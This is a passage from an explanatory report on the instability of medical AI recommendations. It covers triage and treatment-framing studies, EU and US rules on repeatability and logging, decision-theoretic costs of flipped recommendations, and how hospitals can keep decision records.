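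Many of the changes in advice reduced care. After an alteration, the models were about 5 percentage points more likely to switch to telling a patient to stay at home, and about 4 points more likely to do so wrongly, judging by clinicians' answers to the same cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Women fared worse than men. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. For most alterations, advice about whether to see a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often wrongly told women that they didn't need a visit. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home. The researchers also removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. Similar gaps appeared between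 patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men, which fits the idea that writing style carries information about the writer.

In a separate experiment, the models diagnosed patients from 1,333 case descriptions. Seven of the alterations, not counting the two changes of tone, each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the models read a written case description and by 7.6 points when they questioned a simulated patient. These figures don't support the researchers' argument that conversation makes the problem worse.

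They also caution that, although the advice changed, the results don't show that a particular alteration will reliably push it in one direction. A patient could therefore argue that extra spaces might have affected her advice, but not that they must have led to her being sent home.

### Whether doctors are steadier

Doctors also respond to how patients present themselves, so a model's instability is more troubling if the same changes to the text would not change doctors' advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* compares 36 American medical students with four models on 800 texts. Both groups answered the same three questions, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

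Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured stability by mutual information, which indicates how well a person's or model's answers to the original texts predict their answers to the altered ones. A model that almost always gives the same answer scores low even if the alterations never change its answers. A perfectly consistent reader scores 1 bit if they say yes to half the cases, but only 0.14 bits if they say yes to 98% of them. The models in this study almost always recommended a test or referral and almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores may partly reflect this uniformity.

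The same study found the opposite pattern when the format changed. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn case descriptions into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then to summarise them. When students read the summaries instead of the original descriptions, they recommended managing at home over 30% more and medical resources about 20% less. The models' recommendations hardly changed overall. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, in which case the students responded reasonably to worse information. A clinician who relies on an automatic summary may therefore make an unstable decision even if no model recommends anything.

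*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) made a larger comparison between models and qualified doctors. Its benchmark contains 6,232 scenarios built from 1,954 cases, with 7,356 annotations from ten physicians and 226,191 responses from five models. The cases came from Reddit, cancer patients' messages, medical examination questions and short clinical problems. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender in each suitable case, and made the tone colourful or uncertain in cases that contained a patient's own message. The rewordings were milder than in the earlier study, adding at most one or two words to a sentence.

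Three physicians read each original text, and their majority answer counted as correct. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on these texts, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. The physicians' score could not fall below two-thirds, because at least two of the three always matched the majority answer. GPT-4o's score had no such minimum, so its result is somewhat more impressive than the small gap suggests.

Colourful language lowered the scores of both GPT-4o and physicians, but GPT-4o's fell about twice as much. On the Reddit cases, GPT-4o fell from 89.9% to 79.8% and the physicians from 88.1% to 83.1%. On the cancer messages, GPT-4o lost about 10 points and the physicians about 5. Llama-3.3-70B lost roughly as much as the physicians on both sets.

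Some of these changes might have been justified if the new wording made a symptom sound more or less serious. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after rewording. The table gives accuracy on all the original texts, followed by the average change on this subset.

| Who answered | Accuracy on original texts | Change where the physicians' majority stayed the same (points) |
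|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Ambiguous rewordings can't explain losses as large as DeepSeek's and Qwen's. DeepSeek's largest loss was on whether the patient should see a clinician. The summary of results lists that loss as 12.5 points, but the detailed figures average 22.5, which is also consistent with the overall loss of 14.2.

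The physicians' +0.8 is weaker evidence of their stability, because the researchers had selected the cases in which physicians agreed. They dropped between about 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewording, because the physicians' majority had changed. Different physicians may have read the two versions, so many of these changes could reflect differences between doctors rather than the effect of tone. Either way, a patient who contested a model's advice and asked for a panel of three doctors could get a different answer from a different panel.

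MedGemma's accuracy fell only slightly when the texts were changed, but it was low to begin with. On the original texts, it ranged from 70% to 78% across the three questions, whereas giving every patient the more common answer would have scored about 84 to 85%.

Small changes in wording changed the models' advice on two of the messages from cancer patients and Reddit users. One person described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When GPT-4o reworded the message to sound less certain, all five models began to recommend a test or other resource, although the physicians saw no need for one in either version. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The reworded message mentioned "some" difficulty and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests, although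 the physicians still wanted both.

The models in this benchmark generally recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. But in the 2025 study, rewording tended to reduce the care recommended. The two studies used different models and answer formats. The earlier models wrote free-text advice that another model then sorted, while the later ones had to answer yes or no. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the system and how people use it.

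The disadvantage for women was also less consistent. On the original texts, most differences in accuracy between women and men were too small to distinguish from chance. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women when judging whether they should see a clinician. But when the researchers described the same women as men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate for them than for the other group. Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from the women's cases rather than the word "female".

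The benchmark probably hides instability. Each model answered three times and the researchers kept the majority answer, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot once gets a single run. If a model recommends a visit in 80% of runs, two single runs would disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes would disagree only 19% of the time. Four of the models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little room for random variation, and the fifth always took the highest-scoring token.

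A drop in accuracy can understate how often the advice changed. If rewording 100 patients' questions makes eight right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 3 points, although 13 patients have received different advice. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, but the share of patients whose advice changed may have been considerably higher.

Other limits make the results harder to apply to real patients. A model wrote the rewordings, and frightened or uncertain people may write differently. The researchers acknowledge that two versions could differ in meaning even when the physicians gave the same yes-or-no answer to both. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

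### Asking whether a treatment works or doesn't work

A patient's expectations can also affect how they word a question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than those in the triage studies. They wrote pairs of questions about treatments and conditions from 368 systematic reviews, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Other pairs mentioned a relative's experience or a doctor's opinion. Both questions in a pair came with summaries of the same clinical trials, so any difference in the answers came from the question or from chance.

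Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it described the relevant medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain. The researchers then compared pairs of answers that a model gave to the same positive question with pairs that it gave to a positive question and its negative counterpart.

Pairs of answers to the same question agreed in direction 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for pairs of answers to oppositely framed questions. This 4.2-point difference was statistically clear, and agreement was lower with opposite framing in all eight models. But 23.8% of pairs disagreed even when the question was unchanged, so repetition alone would be expected to produce about 24 of every 28 disagreements between answers to oppositely framed questions.

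This quarter includes disagreements that fall short of opposite advice. An answer that reported no difference counted as disagreeing with one that called the evidence uncertain, although a patient might act the same way on both. Gemini may also have misread some answers. However, the models ran at their default settings, which are closer to ordinary use than a temperature of 0.1. The result suggests that run-to-run variation remains substantial even when a model is given the relevant trials.

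Simpler language made little difference. With everyday terms, agreement was 75.5% for repeated questions and 71.9% for opposite ones, compared with 76.1% and 71.5% for technical terms. Yun and colleagues think giving every question the same trial summaries may have reduced the effect of language. A chatbot that searches for its own sources might find different studies for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma", and so give different answers.

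The effect of framing was larger in conversations. In the positive version, the simulated patient asked how effective a treatment was, then mentioned a friend's success and favourable reports online. Next, the patient suggested that they should therefore get the treatment and asked the model to confirm that it was safe. In the last message, the patient thanked the model for recommending the treatment, whether or not it had. The negative version followed the same steps, but with messages slanted against the treatment.

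Across these conversations, agreement was 78.4% when the researchers repeated the positive version and 70.7% when they compared it with the negative one. This 7.7-point gap was more than twice the 3.0-point gap for single questions. It generally widened as the conversation went on, though not for GPT-5.1 or one of the smaller medical models. A patient who disputes advice within the same conversation may therefore get a different answer only because she pushed for it. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation would avoid that pressure, but the answer could still differ by chance.

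## Reliability requirements for medical models

A manufacturer that calls its model reliable may mean either that its risk estimates are right on average or that a patient will get the same answer tomorrow. A model can have one property without the other.

### What "reliable" can mean

The *General Safety and Performance Requirements* in the European Union's regulation on laboratory tests list trueness, meaning freedom from bias, separately from precision, meaning consistency, and treat accuracy as the result of the two. Suppose a blood sample contains exactly 140 mmol/L of sodium. An analyser that reads 130, 140 and 150 on three attempts is right on average but lacks precision. An analyser that reads 146 every time is precise but lacks trueness. Neither is accurate in this sense. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, which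 does not measure precision.

Precision has two parts. Repeatability is agreement between results obtained under the same conditions, such as those from two photographs of a mole taken with one camera a minute apart. Reproducibility is agreement when the site, device or operator changes. A skin classifier could be repeatable at each of two clinics and still give different answers for the same mole, because one clinic's camera produces warmer colours.

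| Property | What a test compares | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Scores of patients with and without the event | AUC |
| Calibration | Predicted risks and observed frequencies | Plot of one against the other |
| Repeatability | Results for one patient under the same conditions | Typical difference between results |
| Reproducibility | Results for one patient at different sites or on different devices | Typical difference between results |
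| Robustness to irrelevant change | Results before and after a change with no clinical meaning | Flip rate |

Tests that use a single finished model cannot detect retraining instability. Miller and Blume argue that a clinical model needs discrimination, calibration, and consistent predictions for individuals across retrainings, and that the usual evaluations cover only the first two. Riley and Collins define a person's estimated risk as reliable if models built in the same way from other samples would give similar estimates.

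Miller and Blume's simulation shows that models can be accurate on average but erratic for individuals. When trained on 5,000 patients, every type of model had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%. But for people just below the decision threshold, the larger neural network's estimates varied almost twice as much as those of the steadiest logistic regression. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the regression.

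A method that is more accurate on average can also be less consistent. In Riley and Collins's simulation, the lasso regression generally gave estimates closer to the true risks than a regression that kept all eleven variables, but its average error varied more from one development sample to the next. A developer who chooses the lasso can therefore expect a more accurate model, but with less certainty about how accurate the one used on patients will be.

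A model can also be stable but wrong, for example because of a unit error. Suppose a hospital's software reads a man's cholesterol of 6 mmol/L as 6 mg/dL instead of converting it to about 232 mg/dL. The risk equation gives him the same misleadingly low risk on every run and at every hospital with the same fault. The software would pass a test of repeatability or reproducibility, and only a comparison with the correct values would reveal the error.

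Stability and calibration are separate but related properties. Riley and Collins argue that unstable estimates eventually show up as poor calibration in new patients. In their simulation, models built from 100 people had widely varying calibration curves. The curves stabilized at about 385 people, but the estimates for individuals still varied a great deal. A good calibration curve is therefore weak evidence that one patient's estimate is stable.

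### What European law requires

The European Union regulates medical software mainly through *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. Annex I, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It does not specify how closely two results must agree, or how often.

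A risk equation satisfies this clause easily, but a language model that samples its words at random is a harder case. Its manufacturer could argue that the intended use requires the same advice each time, not the same wording. That reading is sensible, but someone must decide which replies count as the same advice and how many exceptions to tolerate.

The clause also seems to miss retraining instability, because it concerns the device the manufacturer sells. An image classifier with fixed parameters can be perfectly repeatable even if training with another random seed would have led to the opposite recommendation.

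Another clause in Annex I may be more useful in a dispute. It requires diagnostic devices to have sufficient "accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose", and manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy. If two scans of the same patient give different diagnoses, a hospital can ask for those limits and check whether the difference falls within them. Manufacturers must also reduce the risks that arise when their software interacts with the computer systems around it. This requirement could cover a language model whose advice changes after an upgrade to the software that runs it.

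The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the metrics they used. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but it doesn't set a figure either.

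In Article 15, "consistently" refers to the level of accuracy and robustness, so a model that classified 90% of patients correctly every month could arguably comply even if a monthly rebuild changed which patients were in the other 10%. The article also calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A patient could argue that this covers changes in a recommendation caused by typing errors or a different camera, but "as resilient as possible" is hard to test without an agreed measure. Article 15 sets no such measure, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

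These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date for these products as 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without extra obligations as long as its design stays the same. A manufacturer might claim that retraining a network on newer records leaves the design unchanged, even though retraining can alter many patients' recommendations.

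Other reforms could narrow the rules further. The European Commission (2025) has proposed a revision of the MDR that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, on which the high-risk classification of medical devices depends. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked for tailored rules for medical AI.

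The proposal would also move some software for conditions that are not serious into the lowest risk class, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. The manufacturer could then sell it after declaring that it complies, without a certificate from a notified body, the independent organisation that assesses riskier devices. The general safety and performance requirements, including the repeatability clause, would still bind the manufacturer. But such software might fall outside Article 15. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical tool is high-risk under the AI Act only if a notified body must assess it.

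### American studies and the guides for researchers

The FDA addresses repeatability most directly for software that takes measurements. In its 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, which covers software that extracts numbers from scans, such as a tumour's volume, the agency recommends that manufacturers report both bias and precision. A manufacturer can study repeatability by scanning the same people twice under the same conditions, and reproducibility by changing the scanner, the operator or the site. The acceptable variation depends on what the measurement is for. The guidance sets no general limit, but the agency can question a particular device's figures when it reviews an application.

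These studies would not necessarily show how often a recommendation flips. A 5% variation in measured volume between scans can change the recommendation for a tumour close to the size at which surgeons operate, but it doesn't matter for a much larger one. A manufacturer could use the same pairs of scans to count flips, but the result would depend on how many of the people scanned had tumours near that size.

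TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a study of a prediction model. It governs reporting, so researchers can follow it fully even if their model performs badly. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline from 2025, puts more emphasis on robustness. It advises developers to identify the variations a tool will meet in practice, such as different equipment and operators, and to test the tool against them, but it lets developers decide how much variation is acceptable.

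*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models and the studies that evaluate them. None of its 34 questions is about whether an individual's estimate would stay similar if the model were rebuilt. The closest ones concern sample size, protection against overfitting (fitting a model to accidental features of its data) and the evaluation of calibration. A developer could score well on all of these without checking how much one patient's estimate changes between rebuilds.

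This omission is a little surprising, because Riley and Collins, who helped write the tool, suggested in 2023 that checks of instability should inform the rating of a model's risk of bias. The tool's approach to development may explain the gap. Moons and colleagues compare building a model to manufacturing a drug or a device, which happens once, while evaluation can happen many times. Measuring retraining instability means considering how the same development process could have produced a different model.

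None of these laws and guides sets a numerical limit on how often an individual's recommendation may flip. A single limit would be hard to justify, because a flip can be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another.

### What a flip costs

Decision theory offers a way to tell the trivial flips from the dangerous ones. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and a harm H to a patient who would not. If the patient's true risk is p, the expected gain from treating is

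pB − (1 − p)H

This gain is zero when p = H/(B + H), so that value is the right threshold, t. Above it, treatment does more good than harm on average. Replacing H with t(B + H) turns the expected gain into

(p − t)(B + H)

The expected loss from a wrong decision, whether it withholds useful treatment or gives unhelpful treatment, is therefore |p − t|(B + H). It grows with the distance between the true risk p and the threshold t, and a patient at the threshold loses nothing on average with or without treatment.

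Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%, and a second blood-pressure reading moves one patient from 9.8% to 10.2%. A 10% threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would have the event (B) is nine times the harm of treating someone who would not (H). If his true risk is 9.8%, treating him causes a net expected harm of 0.002 × 10H, or 0.02H. Treating 50 such patients would do as much expected harm as treating one person who was certain not to have the event.

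In Riley and Collins's simulation, one person with a true risk of about 0.5 received estimates ranging from 0.14 to 0.85. How much this instability harms the person depends heavily on the threshold.

| True risk | Threshold | Benefit B | What the models recommend | Cost of a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 10% | 9H | Changes with the second reading | 0.02H |
| 50% | 10% | 9H | All recommend treatment | None is wrong |
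| 50% | 30% | 2.3H | Some wrongly advise against treatment | 0.67H |
| 50% | 50% | H | They disagree | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.43H | Some wrongly recommend treatment | 0.29H |

At a threshold of 50%, the models disagree about this person, but the disagreement causes no loss on average. At 30%, a wrong recommendation causes 33 times as much loss as the one in the blood-pressure example. A flip rate would not measure this difference and would probably make the 50% threshold look worse.

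The argument is sound, but it depends on the true risk, which nobody knows outside a simulation. It is reasonable to conclude that a patient with an estimate of 9.8% is close to the threshold if the estimate comes from a stable and well-calibrated equation, but not if rebuilt versions of the model put the same patient anywhere from 3% to 40%. If the true risk is 30%, withholding the drug causes a loss of 2H, a hundred times the loss in the original example. The reassurance is therefore least justified for patients with the most unstable estimates.

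The threshold must also suit the patient. Suppose a woman with a suspected ovarian tumour has a true risk of 12%, and her hospital's threshold for extensive surgery is 10%. If 10% is also the right threshold for her, a flip in the recommendation does little harm because her risk is close to it. If she fears the larger operation enough to make 40% the right threshold, having it gives her an expected loss of 0.7H, where H is the harm of an unnecessary operation. Her complaint would then be about the threshold, and making the model perfectly stable would not resolve it.

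Coverage decisions fit the formula less well. An insurer may set a cut-off to stay within a budget, and a patient just below it might then gain as much from the service as one just above it. The patient below the cut-off would lose a real benefit, even though the two scores are nearly equal.

### Whether a random seed is a reason

Another objection to flips in a model's recommendation doesn't depend on their consequences. Patients with the same clinical facts have the same claim to treatment, so a clinician who treats one and not the other owes them a reason. If a random seed decided the recommendation, no one can give the untreated patient a reason for it, because the seed has nothing to do with either patient.

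Miller and Blume define competitive models as those whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error any of them achieves. The data give the developer little reason to prefer one of these models over another, and in practice the random seed may determine which one is chosen. Miller and Blume call this "procedural arbitrariness".

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) measure stability as "self-consistency", the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. It equals one minus Miller and Blume's flip rate. When 30 of 100 models recommend treatment, self-consistency is about 58%. Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should abstain when this figure is too low. Their data came mainly from areas such as lending and criminal justice, where passing a case to a person usually does less harm than it might in an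 emergency department.

The objection is weak in the blood-pressure patient's case. Any threshold separates people who are practically alike, even one that a committee of doctors chose carefully. If treating and not treating are equally good for a patient, deciding by coin toss doesn't wrong him, and clinical trials assign treatments at random when doctors don't know which is better. Requiring a clinical reason for every difference in treatment would rule out thresholds altogether.

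Consistency alone does not satisfy the objection. If a developer always uses the same stored seed, patients with the same data get the same recommendation, but it is as arbitrary as before. The software with the cholesterol error also gives the same recommendation to patients with the same data.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) defend a narrower position in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They are concerned about cases where many institutions rely on the same arbitrary system, which shuts the same people out of opportunities everywhere. They deny that a decision is wrong merely because it is arbitrary.

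A formula based on expected loss misses the harm of every hospital making the same error. Suppose 1,000 patients share the same data, and 30 of 100 equally good models misjudge them. If each patient met a model chosen at random, about 300 would get the wrong recommendation. If every hospital uses the same randomly chosen model, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but with one model everywhere, a misjudged patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gets the same error again and may take it as confirmation.

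When a patient's risk really is close to a suitable threshold, a wrong recommendation would do little harm. This outweighs her demand for a clinical reason, and she has little to complain about if the recommendation changes once. The argument no longer holds when models disagree widely about her risk, because nobody can then show that it is close to the threshold. Her demand for a reason is also strongest in these cases. If the hospital cannot give a clinical reason for preferring its model's answer, it cannot show that a mistake would do little harm either.

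### The comparison with clinicians

Defenders of clinical models often reply that doctors are inconsistent too, and the evidence supports them. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson et al., 2017), 49 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Different pathologists agreed with each other 89% of the time for invasive cancer and 43% of the time for atypia.

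Physicians also disagree about general medical advice. In the benchmark by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, physicians scored 90.5%, which implies that about 28% of the three-person panels split two to one and that two physicians from the same panel would disagree about 19% of the time. The questions were yes-or-no, and a physician at a bedside could have asked for more information before answering.

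Whether models are more consistent than clinicians depends on what varies. Rerunning a model on the same file is much like having a pathologist reread a slide. An image classifier with fixed parameters is easily more consistent than a pathologist in this case, but a language model may not be, as the repeated questions in Yun and colleagues' study showed.

Disagreement between two pathologists is more like disagreement between two rebuilt versions of the model, which the classifier's perfect repeatability does not prevent. A fair test would give the same slides to several pathologists and to many versions of the model, and count disagreements in the same way for both. Comparing percentages from separate studies can mislead, because the share of difficult cases differs. Atypia is notoriously difficult to diagnose, so the 53% figure is a poor measure of how consistent pathologists are across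 a normal day's work.

It is unreasonable to require that a model never change its answer on the same case. No clinician could meet that standard, and enforcing it might keep a model out of use even where it would be more consistent than the people it assists. But a model's inconsistency can still be harmful, even though clinicians are inconsistent too. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide can say so, show it to a colleague or order another test. A single risk estimate does not show how unstable it is, and a classifier can return a confident score for an image on which retrained versions of it would disagree.

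Clinicians' inconsistency can also affect the model. If developers train a classifier on one pathologist's reading of each slide, some of the training labels for atypia would have been different had the pathologist read the slides on another day. A patient could then dispute the model's accuracy figure, since it partly measures agreement with diagnoses that the same pathologist might not repeat. PROBAST+AI includes questions on whether researchers defined and assessed outcomes appropriately and in a similar way for all participants, but none specifically about how often the people who made the diagnoses would change them on a second reading.

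## Records needed to reconstruct a recommendation

Suppose a clinic's software advises in March against referring a patient, and she complains in October. If the clinic kept no record at the time, it can only run the software again. A different answer might mean that her data have changed, that the supplier has replaced the model, or that the software chose different words at random. Even if the answer is the same, it wouldn't show what her doctor saw in March. Either way, the clinic cannot tell whether the original recommendation was wrong.

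A decision record stores the inputs, model version, settings, output and human action, so that someone can later reconstruct the recommendation. Hospitals already log who opens a patient's chart and when, but *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that these logs do not record the use of AI models. The paper proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a model runs, and reports trials of it in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

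### What each item lets an examiner test

The record should contain the exact values the model received, with each value's source and measurement time, so that an examiner can look for wrong or outdated entries. For example, in an intensive care unit in Bern, MedLog recorded the output of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average estimated risk was 0.18 when the latest blood tests were less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when they were more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have read the falling score as a sign of recovery when the patient just hadn't had a recent test. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it left out periods when key measurements were missing.

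The record also needs to preserve the inputs as the model received them. To protect privacy, MedLog lets hospitals store links to clinical data instead of copies. But if a laboratory later corrects a potassium result from 6.1 to 4.1, the link may lead to the corrected figure, and an examiner will wonder why the model raised an alarm. A link is sufficient only if the health record also keeps the original value.

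The raw score, before the software applies the threshold, shows how close the patient was to a different recommendation. The threshold and the name of whoever set it help to separate a complaint about the model's estimate from one about the clinic's policy. The model version identifies which model to rerun. The version of the surrounding software is also needed because that software may convert units or fill in missing values.

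A fixed risk equation needs no random seed, but a language model's record should include the temperature and, if the supplier allows one, the seed. Other users' requests can still affect the reply.

For a language model, the record also needs the full prompt, including any standing instructions that the hospital or supplier adds to the patient's message. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build clinical prediction models, includes an option to save each request exactly as sent. This is useful because a typing error or an extra space can change a model's advice. If the software retrieved documents, the record should include the passages it used, so that an examiner can tell whether the model misread a sound guideline or accurately repeated an outdated one.

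Finally, the record should state what the clinician saw and did, and the reasons they gave. In a trial at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, software labelled alerts about tetanus patients "handled" if a clinician interacted with them and "ignored" otherwise. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients, but the label alone doesn't show whether this was neglect or good care. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware that the patient was deteriorating.

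An examiner must also be able to trust that nobody has edited the record. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates care, uses hashes to reveal edits. A hash is a short code computed from a record's contents, and even a small edit produces a different code. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. This reveals changes made after the software has written a record, but it does not detect a blood pressure that a nurse entered incorrectly.

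### Two specimen records

The first specimen returns to the invented clinic with the 10% treatment threshold.

| Item | Entry for a risk score |
|---|---|
| Patient and time | Patient 0417, 9 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Blood pressure | 138 mmHg, one reading by the nurse at 10:31 |
| Cholesterol | 5.9 mmol/L, hospital laboratory, sample of 2 February 2026 |
| Smoking | Non-smoker, patient questionnaire of 2019 |
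| Other inputs | Age 61, male, from the clinic's register |
| Raw score | 9.8% (log-odds −2.220) |
| Threshold | 10%, set by the prescribing committee on 12 January 2026 |
| Recommendation | Do not start the drug |
| Model and software | Equation 2.1, calculator 5.4.0 |
| Seed and settings | None, because the equation is fixed |
| Range from 200 rebuilt models | Central 95% of estimates from 8.1% to 11.9%; 84 models at or above 10% |
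| What the doctor saw | "9.8%, below treatment threshold", without the range |
| Action and reason | No prescription: "Below threshold, patient happy to wait" |

The smoking entry was seven years old. If the patient had taken up smoking since then, an examiner could correct the entry and recalculate. If smoking adds 0.5 to the log-odds in this equation, the log-odds would rise to −1.720 and the risk to about 15%, so the clinic should have recommended the drug. If the clinic had stored only "below threshold", nobody could have worked this out from the record.

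In the second specimen, a nurse on an evening advice line uses a language model to draft a reply.

| Item | Entry for a language model |
|---|---|
| Patient and time | Patient 2280, 14 May 2026, 21:07 |
| Patient's message | "calf sore since tuesday and a bit swolen, prob pulled it at football" |
| Data added from the health record | Age 46, no regular medicines, retrieved at 21:07 |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, full text attached |
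| Retrieved documents | Leaflet on muscle strain, 2019 edition, page 2 attached |
| Model | Requested "triage-large"; supplier returned "triage-large-0417" |
| Serving software | Unknown: the supplier does not disclose it |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 88121 |
| Score and threshold | None |
| Reply | Full text attached; advises rest and ice at home |
| Category of advice | "Manage at home", by sorting rule 3 |
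| Ten further runs at 21:08 | Six "manage at home", four "see a clinician today" |
| What the nurse saw | The first reply only |
| Action and reason | Override, same-day appointment: "One leg swollen, can't rule out a clot" |

The software had retrieved only a leaflet on muscle strain, perhaps because the patient mentioned football. If the model still exists, an examiner could add a leaflet on blood clots and run the model again to see whether the advice changes.

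### When a supplier updates or retires the model

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy of every version. But many language models run on the supplier's computers, and the hospital never has the parameters. If the supplier updates the model, a rerun tests only the new version, so the examiner needs several stored runs of the old one for comparison.

The model name in the record may not identify the version that produced the recommendation. *LeakBench* logs both the model the user requested and the identifier the supplier returned, and flags any mismatch, but it acknowledges that this does not establish that the version stays the same.

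Once the supplier retires the model, no one can rerun it. An examiner can still check the inputs, read the retrieved documents and assess whether the nurse responded sensibly. But it's too late to find out whether correcting "swolen" would have changed the advice, or how often the model would have given the same advice. A hospital can reduce this loss of evidence by choosing a model it can store, or by negotiating a contract that keeps old versions available for as long as patients can complain. If it can do neither, it can run the model several times on the day of the recommendation.

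### Storing one output or several

If the hospital had stored only the first reply about the swollen calf, the record would show that the model advised staying at home. The further runs show that its advice was nearly evenly divided. A single stored output accurately records what the nurse saw, but it doesn't show how much the model's replies to that message vary.

Storing only one answer can hide a model's inconsistency, as the San Diego trial of MedLog shows. A language model read patients' notes to answer questions for a hospital report on sepsis care, and the software repeated questions so that it could take a majority vote. Noori and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on where a patient went after discharge, which the notes often stated outright, but 90.0% on whether a note indicated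 that the patient had already left, where the model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of patients. These questions were for reporting, not treatment advice.

A few runs can still make unstable advice look stable. If a model would give different advice in 20% of runs, five runs will all agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Twenty runs will all agree only about 1% of the time, but they take twenty times as much computing as one run. A hospital could reserve twenty runs for advice that might delay urgent care.

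Rerunning a fixed risk equation on the same inputs gives the same estimate, but its record can include a range of estimates from rebuilt models. The developer could supply this range with the software. The record should also give the share of models on each side of the threshold. In the first specimen, the range "8.1% to 11.9%" shows that the estimates varied by a few percentage points, but not that 42% of the models would have recommended the drug.

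Because repeated runs and rebuilt models measure different kinds of instability, the record should also name what varied.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, not for medical systems. A manufacturer of a medical system could therefore argue that a log of times, errors and alerts is enough, even if it omits the raw score or the prompt.

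Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisations that use the system. Six months is short for medicine, because a patient whose scan wrongly came back clear may not learn of her cancer for a year or more. By then the hospital may have lawfully deleted the log.

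Like Article 15, these duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed separately in Annex III. These include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Because of the exemption for models already on sale, some patients will have no right to rely on these logs even after 2028.

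American rules have focused on describing the model rather than recording individual decisions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and doctors and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. A 2024 rule required this software to show "source attributes" for predictive tools. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. California's attorney general (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

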